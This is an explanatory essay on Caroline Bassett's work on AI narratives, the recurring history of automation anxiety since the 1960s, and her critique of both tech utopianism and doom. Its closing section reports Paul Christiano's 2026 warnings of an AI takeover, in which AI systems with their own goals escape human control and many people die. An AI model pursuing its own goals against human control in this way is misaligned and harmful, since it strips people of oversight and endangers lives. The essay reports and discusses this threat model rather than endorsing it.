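# Caroline Bassett on AI narratives, hype and generative AI

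## Caroline Bassett's career, method and writings on AI

Caroline Bassett is Professor of Digital Humanities at the University of Cambridge and a historian of hostility to computers. Much of her work bears on what scholars call AI narratives, which are stories in fiction, journalism, marketing or scholarship about what machine intelligence is and where it leads. Bassett argues that the hopeful and fearful stories both reuse older stories about automation, make technical change look inevitable, and tend to treat "the human" as if everyone stood to gain or lose together.

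### From *MacUser* to Cambridge

Bassett read English at University College London and then "accidentally became a technology journalist", as she told the Cambridge Alumni Magazine in *What does it means to be human in a technological world?*. She went on to edit *MacUser*, a magazine for owners of Apple computers, and says she was one of the first women in Britain to edit a technology magazine.

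Bassett's work as a journalist shaped her scholarship. In her first job, at a business publication, she saw how far hype and "vapourware" (products that companies announce and never deliver) strayed from what firms built. In *Gender, technology, and resistance*, an Academia Europaea interview of 30 September 2025, she explained that she now calls such promotional pictures "industrial imaginaries". Later, writing about Apple, she noticed that designers could make radical-looking machines and still picture their ideal user as a white Western man. But she also "had a blast", and met women who were hackers, designers and digital artists, some of whom called themselves cyberfeminists. Although she wrote a book called *Anti-Computing*, she said in the interview that she and her co-authors on an earlier book, *Furious*, are "not anti-computing in a global sense".

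She left journalism for a master's degree in media theory at the University of Sussex and stayed to write a doctorate on narrative and new media. She then became a lecturer, reader and professor there, according to Academia Europaea's short biography, *Caroline Bassett*. She ran projects on utopia and science fiction and on big data and communities, and co-founded and directed the Sussex Humanities Lab. Cambridge appointed her its first Professor of Digital Humanities from 1 September 2019, according to Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Professorship of Digital Humanities*. The post included directing Cambridge Digital Humanities, a research centre that dates from 2017. Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, elected her a member in 2020.

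She very probably still directs Cambridge Digital Humanities. The latest dated confirmations are the Academia Europaea interview and the University of Cambridge's advertisement for an *Associate Professor/Professor in Cambridge Digital Humanities*, which named her as director, both from September 2025. The advertisement also described a rotating deputy directorship from January 2026, whose holder may run the centre during research sabbaticals, so someone else could be standing in for her. The centre's undated staff page, *Caroline Bassett*, also lists her as director. One sign of where the research is heading is the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, which offered a three-year post from spring 2026 to work with Bassett and others on AI and the future of creativity.

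### Why a literary scholar studies machines

Digital humanities is the field in which scholars of literature, history and the arts use computers for their research and study how computers affect culture. Using computers for research came first, and the usual founding story is about Roberto Busa, a Jesuit who worked with IBM to index the writings of Thomas Aquinas. In *Full Stack Feminism and the Digital Humanities*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot in which Bassett also appeared, the historian Sharon Webb pointed out that perhaps 60 or 70 women punched the cards for him, a fact that Melissa Terras and Julianne Nyhan recovered much later. Scholars now digitise archives and run language-processing software over thousands of historical texts at a time.

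Bassett leans toward the humanities side of digital humanities (DH). "For me, DH is a cultural study, or it is nothing", she told Academia Europaea. People in the field used to separate "hacking", which meant building things, from "yacking", which meant talking about them, and many thought building counted for more. On The Good Robot podcast, Bassett wanted to drop the distinction, for a reason that applies directly to AI. In her view, people make tools within social as well as technical arrangements, so tools are political before anyone uses them. She "profoundly" denies that a tool is neutral until someone uses it, an assumption that seems natural to anyone who thinks of AI as something to hack with.

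She takes this further than the political theorist Langdon Winner. She reads him as holding that some technologies are exceptionally political, whereas she thinks all of them are. The drawback is that calling every technology political doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. She distinguishes between technologies by asking plainer questions about who benefits and who loses, which can have quite different answers for a phone and a border camera.

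She is equally wary of the opposite mistake, technological determinism, which holds that machines by themselves cause social change. On The Good Robot, she used the scholar Anne Balsamo's phrase "incurably informed" to describe digital humanities. She said people in the field need to know how technological systems work at every level but still resist treating them as the cause of social change.

Her examples are more concrete than the theory. She told the Cambridge Alumni Magazine that self-driving cars, which seem to have little to do with literature or philosophy, change how people interact and raise questions of power and social division. Another example is a language system that engineers train on text from the internet. The text comes from a subset of people who speak English, yet the engineers "expect the results to be neutral". She says computer scientists talk about "the" human whom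 machines will help, while humanities scholars have always asked which humans, and in whose interest. Computer science, she says, is very bad at such questions. That undersells the computer scientists who have spent years measuring bias in their own systems, but her complaint about the phrase "the human" still stands.

### Media archaeology, AI narratives and language models

Bassett's historical method is media archaeology, the study of forgotten or abandoned episodes in media history to question the idea of steady progress. She brought an example, a Bakelite camera called a Purma, when she sat for Corpus Christi College's portrait *Professor Caroline Bassett*. The camera once looked modern, partly because it was mass-produced, and now looks quaint. It still takes pictures if you can find the film. A media archaeologist is interested in how such an object looked when it was new and what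 people then expected of it.

Historical episodes can be dug up in the same way as objects. In 1960s Britain, a short-lived league against computing claimed about 4,000 members when the country had about 4,000 computers. Bassett enjoys the coincidence more than she relies on it, but the episode shows that some people organised early against a technology whose spread now looks inevitable. She told CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre for the humanities and social sciences, that the form in which a technology reaches the public "can easily appear to be the only form possible". Evidence that people once had other ideas about how to develop it, and for whose benefit, weakens that impression.

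In *Anti-Computing*, Bassett first examines each case on its own terms and in its own time. Her cases include a philosopher at the US debates over "cybernation" (automation by computer) in the 1960s and the critic F. R. Leavis's quarrel with C. P. Snow about science and literature. She then looks for what links the cases. She describes the result as media archaeology treated, "perhaps heretically", as a form of cultural studies. This might seem heretical to media archaeologists because they often begin with the hardware and distrust explanations that begin with audiences, meanings and politics, the central concerns of cultural studies. Bassett thinks the two fields are closer than some of their members would like. Her method can show that a worry has arisen before, but not how common it was, because the historian picks the cases.

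The notion of an AI narrative is similarly loose. "AI is not only a technology, but also a story", the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wrote, as quoted by Rudolph (2024) in *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023). Handbook of critical studies*. If that story can be a novel, a keynote speech or a newspaper column, it is hard to say which texts count. Slocombe (2024), in *AIs reading AI narratives?*, sets out the difficulties of treating AI narratives as a discrete body of texts at all. This is not a serious problem for Bassett, who argues from episodes rather than counts. Anyone who wanted to test how often AI narratives take the shape she describes would first have to decide which texts to include.

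Her recent remarks concern large language models (LLMs), systems that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In each of an enormous number of training steps, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of a text with the actual one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, put such a model behind a simple chat window. With a reservation typical of her, Bassett calls LLMs "today's AI, if we accept the term".

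### The works in order

Bassett's principal publications on technology and its stories, with what each contributes, are these:

- 2007: *The Arc and the Machine*, a book on the subject of her doctorate, is about narrative in digital media.
- 2018: "The computational therapeutic", an article in the journal *AI and Society*, is a study of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, as "a history of the present".
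- 2019: Bassett and Roberts (2019), in *Automation now and then*, compare the automation debates of the 1950s and 1960s with today's, and explain their return with the idea of the topos, a stock theme that comes back in new settings, which they take from the media historian Erkki Huhtamo.
- 2019: In *Furious*, Bassett, Sarah Kember and Kate O'Riordan make a feminist case against the promise that digital technology means a better future for all.
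- 2021: Alexander, Bassett and colleagues (2021), in *Ghosts, Robots, Automatic Writing*, introduce text-generating AI partly through speculative fiction, including a study guide and exam paper from an imagined future.
- 2022: *Anti-Computing* is her history of dissent from computers and computerised culture, from the mid-twentieth century to roughly the present.
- 2023: "Automation anxiety: A critical history", a chapter with Roberts, carries the question of why debates about computers and work keep recurring into the discussion of AI.
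- 2024: Bassett (2024), in *The author, poor bastard*, takes up writing, creativity and AI.

The last two are easy to miss because Academia Europaea's list of her selected publications, *Caroline Bassett*, and her University of Cambridge faculty page, *Prof. Caroline Bassett*, both stop at 2019. The 2023 chapter is the seventh in Simon Lindgren's *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, according to Libris, the Swedish national library catalogue. The 2024 chapter opens the "AI Authors" section of *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature*, though the book came out in early 2025, according to King's College London's *New handbook explores the future of literature in the AI era* (2025).

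### Before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the natural dividing line in this list. Vadde (2024) observes in *Inside and outside the Language Machines* that it reached the general public in a way that its predecessor GPT-3 had not. Everything Bassett published up to and including *Anti-Computing* came before ChatGPT, so those works don't assess the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people have used since.

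Bassett's work on AI began before ChatGPT. While still at Sussex, she joined Berry and colleagues on the panel *Critical Digital Humanities and Machine-Learning*. In January 2017 she gave a talk on the automation scares of the 1960s, *The first time as argument*, which asked how old themes revive. She also told The Good Robot about a project in which humanities scholars and technologists trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT, to write fiction. She had therefore worked with language models before most of her readers had heard of them, but those models were much weaker than later ones, which limits how far any judgement about their prose carries over.

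Bassett published two pieces of scholarship after ChatGPT's release, and only the 2024 chapter is about AI writing. The 2023 chapter is about labour and automation. Bassett and Roberts may well have drafted it before ChatGPT existed, because it appeared in a handbook of 76 chapters by 127 contributors, and books of that size take a long time to assemble.

The remaining sources are interviews. In *Automation Anxiety*, from 2024, the year Cambridge launched its doctoral programme in digital humanities, she said that what people do with AI's new possibilities "depends on us; it's not about whether AI is good or evil". A two-part interview on the podcast AI and You followed that November. Episode *229* (2024) was largely an introduction to digital humanities, and in *230* she discussed psychology, mass movements, science fiction and the Silicon Valley companies. The Academia Europaea interview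 of September 2025 has her most direct comments on LLMs that can be dated, including the claim that they narrow expression towards what is already canonical.

Two other interviews are harder to date. The Good Robot's page was updated in February 2025, but the references to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and to a "recently completed" *Anti-Computing* suggest that the interview was recorded in about 2021 or 2022. The Cambridge Alumni Magazine profile, in which she hopes for machine writing that is "fundamentally not human", is undated. It describes *Anti-Computing* as her latest book, so it could have been published before or after ChatGPT's release. She may have expressed that hope before ChatGPT, and it would be rash to assume she still held it when she complained about narrowing in 2025.

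In an interview with Academia Europaea, Bassett said it is "obvious why and how language models are gender biased: they learn from us". She cited no experiment, and the format did not require one. Her claims about LLMs need checking against other people's measurements, while her claims about the 1960s mostly do not, because they rest on years of archival work.

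## How old stories about automation return as new ones

Bassett's work on the 1960s supports the argument that debates about automation repeat. A new kind of machine appears, and its promoters call it unprecedented. Most people have not used it yet, so they imagine its effects through familiar hopes and fears, such as robots taking workers' jobs or making a life of leisure possible. Then the machine becomes ordinary, or fails to do what people expected, and the debate dies down. By the time the next machine appears, most people have forgotten that debate, and they have it again as if it were new.

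Bassett and Roberts call the stock material topoi, a term they take from Huhtamo. In classical rhetoric, topoi were ready-made formulas that a speaker could draw on. One of Huhtamo's examples is the reported panic of audiences at the Lumière brothers' 1895 film of an arriving train. It resembled reactions a century earlier to a ghost show, the Fantasmagorie. The two devices were quite different, but audiences seem to have brought the same expectations to both.

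A topos doesn't explain why an old fear takes hold in one decade and not another. The two scholars explain this through revived salience, the process by which an old concern regains force when new technology and politics give it a fresh setting. In *Anti-computing*, Bassett (2021) develops the idea from Valerie Traub, a historian of sexuality who studied how ways of understanding the body disappear for long periods and come back altered. How a concern has changed matters as much as its return. For example, British opponents of databases in the 1970s and those today share a theme, but they face different machines and a different political climate.

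Bassett therefore calls dissent "erratically predictable". She expects hostility to computers to return in partly familiar terms, but she can't say when. A prediction without a date is hard to prove wrong, so hers is more useful as advice to look for precedents than as a forecast.

### Why people forget

The cycle depends on forgetting, and Bassett offers several explanations for it. One is that people attach an objection to a particular device, so the objection seems to disappear when the device does. Trade unions once responded to fears about early computer screens and pregnancy by calling for iron aprons, a demand that now sounds bizarre. In the 1990s, some photographers objected that Photoshop would destroy photographs' value as evidence. Few people connect that objection with deepfakes, though they raise much the same problem. Bassett also asks readers whether they once objected on principle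 to automated passport gates, and whether they remember when they stopped.

Another explanation is commercial. Companies that sell upgrades keep enough of the old product for customers to find their way around, but advertise only what is new. Bassett links this to the computer itself, which has to "forget" one program to run the next. This link is less persuasive, because the way a computer's memory works is weak evidence of how people remember.

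She lectured on the subject to a general audience in January 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. Cambridge in America's notice, titled *Boston, MA*, said the lecture would examine why people are anxious about digital changes that seem to offer a new future or pose "radically new risks". It also said her work explores why dissent is forgotten and under what circumstances it revives.

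### Automation before the computers came

The main example begins in 1956, when the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee held hearings on automation. Its chairman, Wright Patman, said the word "automation" was too new for the dictionary but appeared in almost every magazine. In Britain that year, a government department called automation "a new word for what is both old and new" and offered three competing definitions.

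The first witness in Washington was John Diebold, whose 1952 book had helped to popularise the word "automation". As Bassett and Roberts recount, Diebold admitted that automatic control went back at least to a flour mill of 1784, but still insisted that automation was new. He considered car factories that moved parts mechanically from one operation to the next merely more mechanised. For him, automation meant an oil refinery that monitored and controlled its own continuous process, or data processing in an office. Diebold defended his claim of novelty by admitting that there were precursors and then defining automation so that they didn't count.

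Diebold had taken the idea of a "second industrial revolution" from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1948 book, Wiener had argued that the first industrial revolution devalued manual work and that the second would devalue mental work. He expected skilled scientists and administrators to survive, but thought the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. Diebold doubted that mass unemployment would follow and complained of a "mystical pseudoscience of robots and giant brains". The hearings favoured Diebold's view. Patman reported that no witness had opposed automation, and union leaders asked only that employers manage it for the benefit of workers. Employment was high, which must have made agreement easier.

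Hardly anyone had seen a computer in mid-1961, when the United States had 5,371 of them and the military owned 40 per cent. Bassett and Roberts conclude that debates about automation can run ahead of the technology, because people bring to them attitudes formed elsewhere. That seems right, but the figure shows only that people feared automation before computers were common. Computers did spread, so the people who expected them to were not fantasising.

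### The cybernation scare

In 1962 the political scientist Donald Michael coined "cybernation" for the combination of automation and computers. In a report called *The Silent Conquest*, Michael predicted mass unemployment that would fall hardest on groups who were already badly off, and wondered how everyone else would fill their free time if they worked four-day weeks. Michael also thought no moratorium was possible. *The New York Times* put the report on its front page under the headline "Automation Report Sees Vast Job Loss", and commentators began to speak of a "cybernation scare".

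Two years later, 32 social critics and economists sent President Johnson *The Triple Revolution*, a statement about revolutions in cybernation, nuclear weaponry and human rights. Cybernation, they wrote, would bring "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour, so jobs could no longer be the usual way for people to get a share of what the economy produced. They wanted the government to ease the change with public works, cheap housing, income redistribution and union representation for the unemployed. They feared a badly managed transition but were hopeful about what would follow, so Bassett and Roberts treat automation anxiety and automation fever as parts of the same episode.

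Some people were sceptical even then. George Terborgh, writing for a manufacturers' organisation, argued that the disruption would be temporary and that people would consume more as factories produced more. The sociologist Daniel Bell thought that Michael had exaggerated how widely employers would use computers. Bell's later picture of a society organised around knowledge became more influential, and "cybernation" dropped out of use. Bassett and Roberts cite the political scientist James Block, who blamed this on business interests and a left too attached to the working poor to imagine life without work. They add that the predicted end of work did not come, which was probably the main reason.

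### New York, June 1964

Speakers voiced both hopes and fears about automation at the First Annual Conference on the Cybercultural Revolution, which the programmer and activist Alice Mary Hilton convened at a New York hotel in June 1964. Bassett reconstructs the conference from its published proceedings and a 2010 interview with Hilton. Most speakers assumed that cybernation would happen, and argued about how soon, who would suffer during the transition, and what people would do afterwards.

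James Boggs, a Black car worker and civil rights activist, wanted full cybernation, and quickly. Unions had only grudgingly admitted Black workers, so the last people into the factories would be the first out, and speeches about the dignity of labour did not impress Boggs much. Victor Perlo, a left-wing economist, replied to talk of a workless future that capitalism, and not the machine, caused unemployment. New wants would create new jobs, and Perlo suggested programmers and astronauts. The feminist writer Betty Friedan observed that most of those discussing the cybercultural revolution were men, and that middle-class housewives with modern appliances already knew what involuntary leisure was like. (Hilton could not remember Friedan being there, but the proceedings record the remarks.)

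The philosopher Hannah Arendt declined to speak for any group and spoke about the position of "the average citizen". Her argument, the bleakest of the conference, was that people can adapt to almost anything because the world they live and act in shapes them, but empty time gives them nothing to adapt to. The citizens of ancient Greece had managed without jobs because politics kept them busy, but Arendt saw no reason to expect politics or culture to arise by itself once work was gone. Hilton noted drily that it always seemed to be other people who couldn't handle leisure.

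Bassett admires Arendt but points out that Arendt had little to say to Boggs or Friedan. That gap matters because both had described people who were already living without paid work, which was the closest thing to evidence that anyone at the conference had.

### The utopias come back

In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the entrepreneur Martin Ford asked whether *The Triple Revolution* had been wrong or just too early. He concluded that it was too early, because computers had barely entered the workplace in the 1960s, when incomes were rising and unemployment was low. He saw stagnant wages and growing inequality as signs that automation was now having an effect. Bassett and Roberts find the same reasoning, with a happier ending, in Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), which argues that earlier revolutionaries could not deliver a society of plenty because their machines were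 not good enough, but that today's machines are.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams also call for full automation in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They argue that a society beyond capitalism would otherwise have to choose between abundance and freedom. In their view, machines can produce the goods while people get their time back, supported by a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Participants at the 1964 conference had discussed a similar scheme called "Living Certificates".

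Bassett and Roberts call full automation as an exit from capitalism "a chimera". Left-wing writers have hoped for decades that technology would carry society past capitalism without a revolution, and the Danish artist Asger Jorn was already arguing in 1958 that automation could free everyone's creativity. But the machines that arrive always fall short of the ones imagined. Bassett and Roberts also object to the political strategy of Srnicek and Williams, who describe their demands as antagonistic but propose to pursue them through think tanks and the state. Srnicek and Williams rely on a trend within capitalism for the force that conflict between workers and employers once supplied.

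Their last reason comes from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who in the 1960s took seriously the possibility that necessary labour would end but doubted that this would free anyone. Consumer society shapes people's desires, and they will carry those desires into their free time. Sharing out the proceeds of automation might therefore bring abundance without making people much freer.

This works well against Bastani, whose case depends on the machines finally being ready. It is less fair to Srnicek and Williams. In a passage that Bassett and Roberts quote, they say the left should target automation "as a political project", which suggests they don't expect technology to be enough on its own. Bassett and Roberts are more generous about why automation appeals. Other critics on the left had objected that a basic income would deprive workers of the power to strike. Bassett and Roberts reply that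 many workers have already lost much of their collective power, and that this is partly why automation looks like a way out.

### Harvey Matusow's society

A few years after the New York conference, the worry in Britain was less about jobs than about records. Harvey Matusow, an American, moved to England and founded the International Society for the Abolition of Data Processing Machines in about 1968. He had earlier joined the Communist Party, informed on it to the FBI, testified against supposed communists in the McCarthy era, confessed to lying under oath and gone to prison. The society's emblem was a catapult, and its members talked of punching extra holes in the cards that carried their bills. An interview on John Peel's radio show in 1969 brought in many letters.

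This is the league that, according to Bassett in the Cambridge Alumni Magazine, once claimed a member for every computer in Britain. In the book, she cites newspaper reports from 1969 and 1970 that put the numbers of members and computers at about 5,000 each, rather than 4,000, and later claims of up to 7,000 members. The computer count is fairly reliable, but the membership figures seem to have come from Matusow, a confessed perjurer, and Bassett warns that political organisations notoriously inflate such numbers. She describes the society as partly a creation of the press, and it also helped to sell Matusow's book of "computer atrocities".

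Matusow feared that nobody would question a computer's record even when it was wrong, and that a person whose name went into a database would never get it out. Bassett traces these fears to his experience of helping to compile blacklists. He knew that a name on a list could ruin someone whether or not there was any evidence behind it. The society had faded by the mid-1970s, as computers became routine in offices, but its complaint about unchallengeable records is still recognisable in arguments over automated decisions.

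### Eight kinds of objection

Bassett sorts such episodes in order to compare them. She starts with a division she thinks most people use without noticing, between hostility to computers themselves and hostility to the people who control them. She rejects it because it lets everyone avoid blame. The head of a social media company can blame violence on culture, and a government that has stirred up hatred can blame the platform. She instead proposes eight categories, each of which can include both sorts of complaint.

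The right-hand column applies Bassett's categories to the dispute over driverless cars, which is a fair test because people have gone as far as setting the cars on fire in San Francisco.

| Bassett's category | What people object to | In the dispute over driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Computers give power to states and companies, or escape control | Cameras on the cars record the street, and residents don't decide who sees the footage |
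| Livelier computers | Machines displace people | Taxi drivers lose work |
| Hollowed-out everyday life | Automation thins out social contact | Passengers ride alone, with nobody to talk to |
| Threat to human culture | Computing crowds out older arts and skills | Driving declines as a skill, though few would call it an art |
| General accident | Complex systems cause disasters that nobody intended | A fault could stop or misdirect a whole fleet |
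| Horrible humans | Computers let people behave badly | Passengers may do things that a driver would have prevented |
| Standardisation | Calculation replaces judgement | Software replaces the nod or wave between drivers |
| Too much information | Data piles up faster than anyone can interpret it | The cars collect far more than anyone will review |

The exercise is useful because the complaints need different remedies. Compensating taxi drivers for lost work, for example, would not address objections to the cameras, which might call for a strict limit on keeping footage. Anyone who attributes the burning of a car to "fear of unemployment" may have misunderstood why the crowd was angry.

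Two other lists cut across the eight categories. One contains 17 emotional registers, from boredom and unease to hatred and joy. The other contains nine theoretical positions, including primitivism, theological objections and the defence of tradition. A taxi driver who writes to a councillor and a teenager with a lighter might share a category but have very little else in common. In the book's conclusion, Bassett charts a general taxonomy, returns to "horrible humans" and asks why that category has become such a popular way to assign blame.

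She acknowledges that the scheme is provisional and does not rest on systematic data. Some people she showed it to suggested extra categories. The larger problem is that the eight categories are so broad that almost any complaint about a computer will fit at least one. This makes it easy to match a letter from 1969 with a protest today, so such a match is weaker evidence of recurrence than it seems.

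### What past alarms can't settle

Bassett and Roberts accept that an old fear can still be correct. They say they see the 1960s as neither a prophecy of the present nor proof that such scares come to nothing, and they decline to judge whether Ford has better grounds for alarm than *The Triple Revolution* had. They object to what they call "correctionism", the assumption that people in the past were wrong because their machines and their understanding of them were primitive, while we see clearly because ours are better. Correctionists reduce a many-sided argument to a failed forecast and lose sight of Boggs, Friedan and Perlo.

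As a point about history this is convincing. But Bassett and Roberts also call it naive to think that the outcome depends "in any simple fashion" on measurable technical developments, and here they pass too quickly over what the technology can now do. Language models can write a working program or a readable letter on request, which no computer could do in 1964. That gives people at least one good reason to say that this time is different, however many earlier alarms were false. People can find out what present systems can do only by testing them.

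In her 2017 talk, Bassett summed up what the participants of 1964 were arguing over as "who benefits/when?" Following the critic Walter Benjamin, she and Roberts treat such arguments as unfinished. Nobody in the 1960s settled how people should get an income if employers needed fewer of them, because employers went on needing them for the time being.

The economist Daniel Susskind draws a different lesson from a longer stretch of the same history. His Gresham College lecture *Automation Anxiety*, given on 9 September 2025, ranged from the Luddites, who smashed framing machines early in the Industrial Revolution, to the burning cars of San Francisco. The summary says that their main worry, that there would not be enough work, proved wrong "time and again", but that they also had legitimate grievances. Susskind judges whether the forecast was right, which Bassett and Roberts refuse to do, and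 readers need that judgment. The three are closer on the grievances. Even if an economy ends up with as many jobs as before, people whose trade has gone can still be abandoned. Boggs's fear in 1964 was about who would lose their factory jobs first, and plenty of jobs elsewhere would not have resolved it.

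## Why Bassett distrusts both promises of utopia and warnings of catastrophe

Boggs asked who would lose out from automation, and Bassett asks the same of anyone who says technology will save or ruin everybody. She thinks enthusiasts and alarmists make several of the same mistakes. These mistakes are separate, so evidence that people haven't made one may not show that they haven't made the others.

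### What vapourware taught her

As a reporter, Bassett saw a gap between hype and product. Another gap opens when a product works but doesn't bring the better society its promoters predicted. She gave the Cambridge Alumni Magazine the example of virtual space, which in the 1990s looked like a place for new kinds of literature and new forms of life. "What did we get?" she said. "Facebook." Facebook did what its makers said it would do, but the new culture didn't follow.

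Bassett therefore suggests that we "decouple" technical progress from social progress and judge them separately. In the promises she distrusts, the next technology is always going to be better, if not now then "in exactly five minutes", and a better world will soon follow.

The linguist Emily Bender finds what Bassett would call an industrial imaginary in the field's name. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy and colleagues coined the term in a 1950s grant proposal because they needed one name for several unrelated problems and wanted to keep their distance from Wiener's cybernetics. She adds that people who use it now benefit from their audiences' familiarity with science fiction, and that it suggests a single technology folds proteins, plays chess and transcribes speech. That last objection is somewhat weaker now that one language model can translate, write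 programs and hold a conversation, but Bender's history helps to explain why Bassett accepts the term only with reservations.

### Obstacles that are always temporary

In *Anti-Computing*, Bassett objects to teleological accounts, which treat computing as moving towards a fixed end. People who hold this view see that computing has kept spreading, and take its spread to be human progress or the leading edge of it. They think a technical bottleneck, a law or a protest can only delay computing's advance until somebody finds a way round it. They may admit that they can't foresee where computing will go, but they are sure that nothing will stop it.

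This reasoning excuses people from answering objections. Someone who complains about state surveillance may have a good argument, but if surveillance is coming anyway, nobody has to consider the argument. Bassett thinks bulk data collection spread in much this way. Many people disliked it but few contested it, and once governments had built it into their systems, people found it hard to imagine doing without it.

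Bassett concedes that if critics of computing wanted less of it, they have failed. The episodes she recovers show that people objected, but not that they could have changed the outcome. Cases where protest stopped or redirected a technology would be better evidence that they could have, but most of the protests she describes faded.

A forecast that computers will go on improving becomes teleological when the forecaster leaves out the investors, governments and customers whose decisions would make it come true.

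### The singularity, with owners

Bassett's most extreme example is the singularity, the predicted moment when technology turns human beings into something qualitatively different or leaves them behind. She quotes the philosopher Russell Blackford, who describes an optimistic version, in which the new people are "us … greatly changed", and a pessimistic one, in which they are usurpers. She says the firmest believers question only what will happen when the singularity comes.

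Bassett turns to science fiction because novelists ask on what terms people would live enhanced or endless lives. In Marge Piercy's *Body of Glass*, a town is defended by Yod, a cyborg who is stronger and quicker than any human but is owned by his maker. Paying him would mean recognising him as a citizen, and the townspeople could then no longer simply demand his protection. Yod eventually chooses to die and to end his series. In Hannu Rajaniemi's Fractal novels, people whose minds are uploaded to computers can live indefinitely, but as the property of a power that copies them and puts them to work. Because they can't die, death no longer frees them from their debts.

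In both cases, the quality of an artificial or uploaded life depends heavily on who owns it, and predictions about machine intelligence seldom cover ownership. Bassett admits that she chose novels that supported her point.

In the same chapter, Bassett noted that prominent technologists and scientists were already warning in 2021 that human existence was at stake. The press reported these warnings, but she thought most people didn't believe them enough to care. Fiction avoids this problem because readers can care about a future without believing in it. She wrote that whether the warnings are right "is not the issue here".

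### Good for whom?

Bassett told Academia Europaea in 2025 that "fake universalism" pervades writing about digital culture. She said that what is good for one group often makes things worse for another, but writers assume that a technology is good for everyone. When the mood changes and they decide that "this stuff is evil", they still assume that it affects everyone equally.

If a bank replaces its call centre with a chatbot, customers who want to check a balance at midnight benefit, but the operators lose their jobs and customers with unusual problems may be worse off too. Saying that AI has improved banking, or ruined it, hides most of this. Some effects are universal, or nearly so, and it is accurate to describe them that way. The criticism applies only where the effects differ, and that has to be checked case by case.

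Bassett says the core subject of *Furious* is "cruel optimism", a phrase from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant. Berlant meant an attachment to something people hope will improve their lives but which stands in the way of their flourishing. They hold on to the hope because giving it up would also hurt. A woman in a male-dominated company might put up with its hierarchy for years because she expects the next wave of technology to end it, and her patience helps the hierarchy last. Bassett was thinking especially of promises about gender and sexuality. She accepts that computing brings new developments, but denies that it "resets the world" and pushes centuries of discrimination aside.

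She and her co-authors were also furious about waste. They wanted people to weigh computing's possibilities against the harm it does to particular groups and regions and to the environment.

### "Future people"

In the same interview, Bassett says that people who believe their own technology changes everything stop caring about history and earlier injustices, because only the present and its possibilities seem to matter. This "short-termism" leads them to demand technologies to safeguard "future people" while overlooking the threats and discrimination that computing brings now.

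Bassett accuses people who worry about the distant future of short-termism. She seems to mean that people who ignore the past have only the enthusiasms of the moment to guide their guesses about what the future will need. She names nobody, but the phrase "future people" is common among longtermists, who think that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. In the 2024 interview *Automation Anxiety*, she similarly said that we are "dazzled by the new" and often ignore questions of justice and equality until it is too late.

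A longtermist could reply that neglecting future people is an old injustice too, as when one generation leaves its pollution to the next. Concern for future people may also not compete with concern for present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can worsen existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. If so, work on today's harms also protects people who aren't born yet. Bassett's remark is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the future as a reason to ignore the present, but she doesn't show how many people do this.

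### Cheerful doom, and hope

For the conclusion of *Anti-Computing*, Bassett examined 64 critical books about technology, relying largely on their titles, descriptions and readers' comments. Amazon suggested most of them after she started from three or four others. Several announced a last chance to save democracy or humanity. Many had a cheerful tone about the end of the world, which she called "insincere fatalism".

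Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so they are poor evidence of what the writers believed. Bassett's complaint about the remedies is stronger. Readers learned that a few companies were wrecking public life, then got advice on switching off their phones. Bassett wants political change on the scale of the problem. She also finds a "cruel pessimism" in fatalistic books about computing, a reversal of Berlant's phrase "cruel optimism".

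Bassett doesn't argue that people should reject computers. "So, I am not declaring for anti-computing", she writes early in the book, and she says she isn't asking for a go-slow either. She thinks other kinds of computing are possible and could serve as "tools for justice". On The Good Robot, she described good technology as the kind we could make "on an equitable and just basis", and added that much of what already exists can help us make it.

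At the end of *Anti-Computing*, Bassett borrows the critic Terry Eagleton's distinction between optimism, which looks for security, and hope, which accepts uncertainty. At the end of the 2025 interview, she says, "I guess in the end, I am hopeful."

### When the product works

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are hard to judge for anyone whose view of technology was shaped by vapourware, products that are announced but never arrive. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. Anyone who saw the first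 figure and dismissed agents as vapourware was wrong within about a year.

Bassett made no such forecast. But her lesson from vapourware is a rule of thumb about how far to trust announcements, and here the rule would have misled people, because the better technology really was about to arrive.

The result leaves her claims about distribution intact and makes them more pressing. The score doesn't show who keeps the money a client saves, or what happens to the designer who would have done the job. Freelancers might lose commissions to an agent that completes two projects in five to a professional standard, as they never did to vapourware. This reply is an inference from her argument, since her latest dated interview appeared shortly before the index.

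Fast progress doesn't justify the teleological account either. The score rose because companies chose to spend heavily on better agents, and people can argue about such choices.

### When everyone stands to lose

The question "for whom?" is a weaker reply to people who warn of extinction, because extinction would affect everyone. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave such a warning in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

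Christiano told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent.

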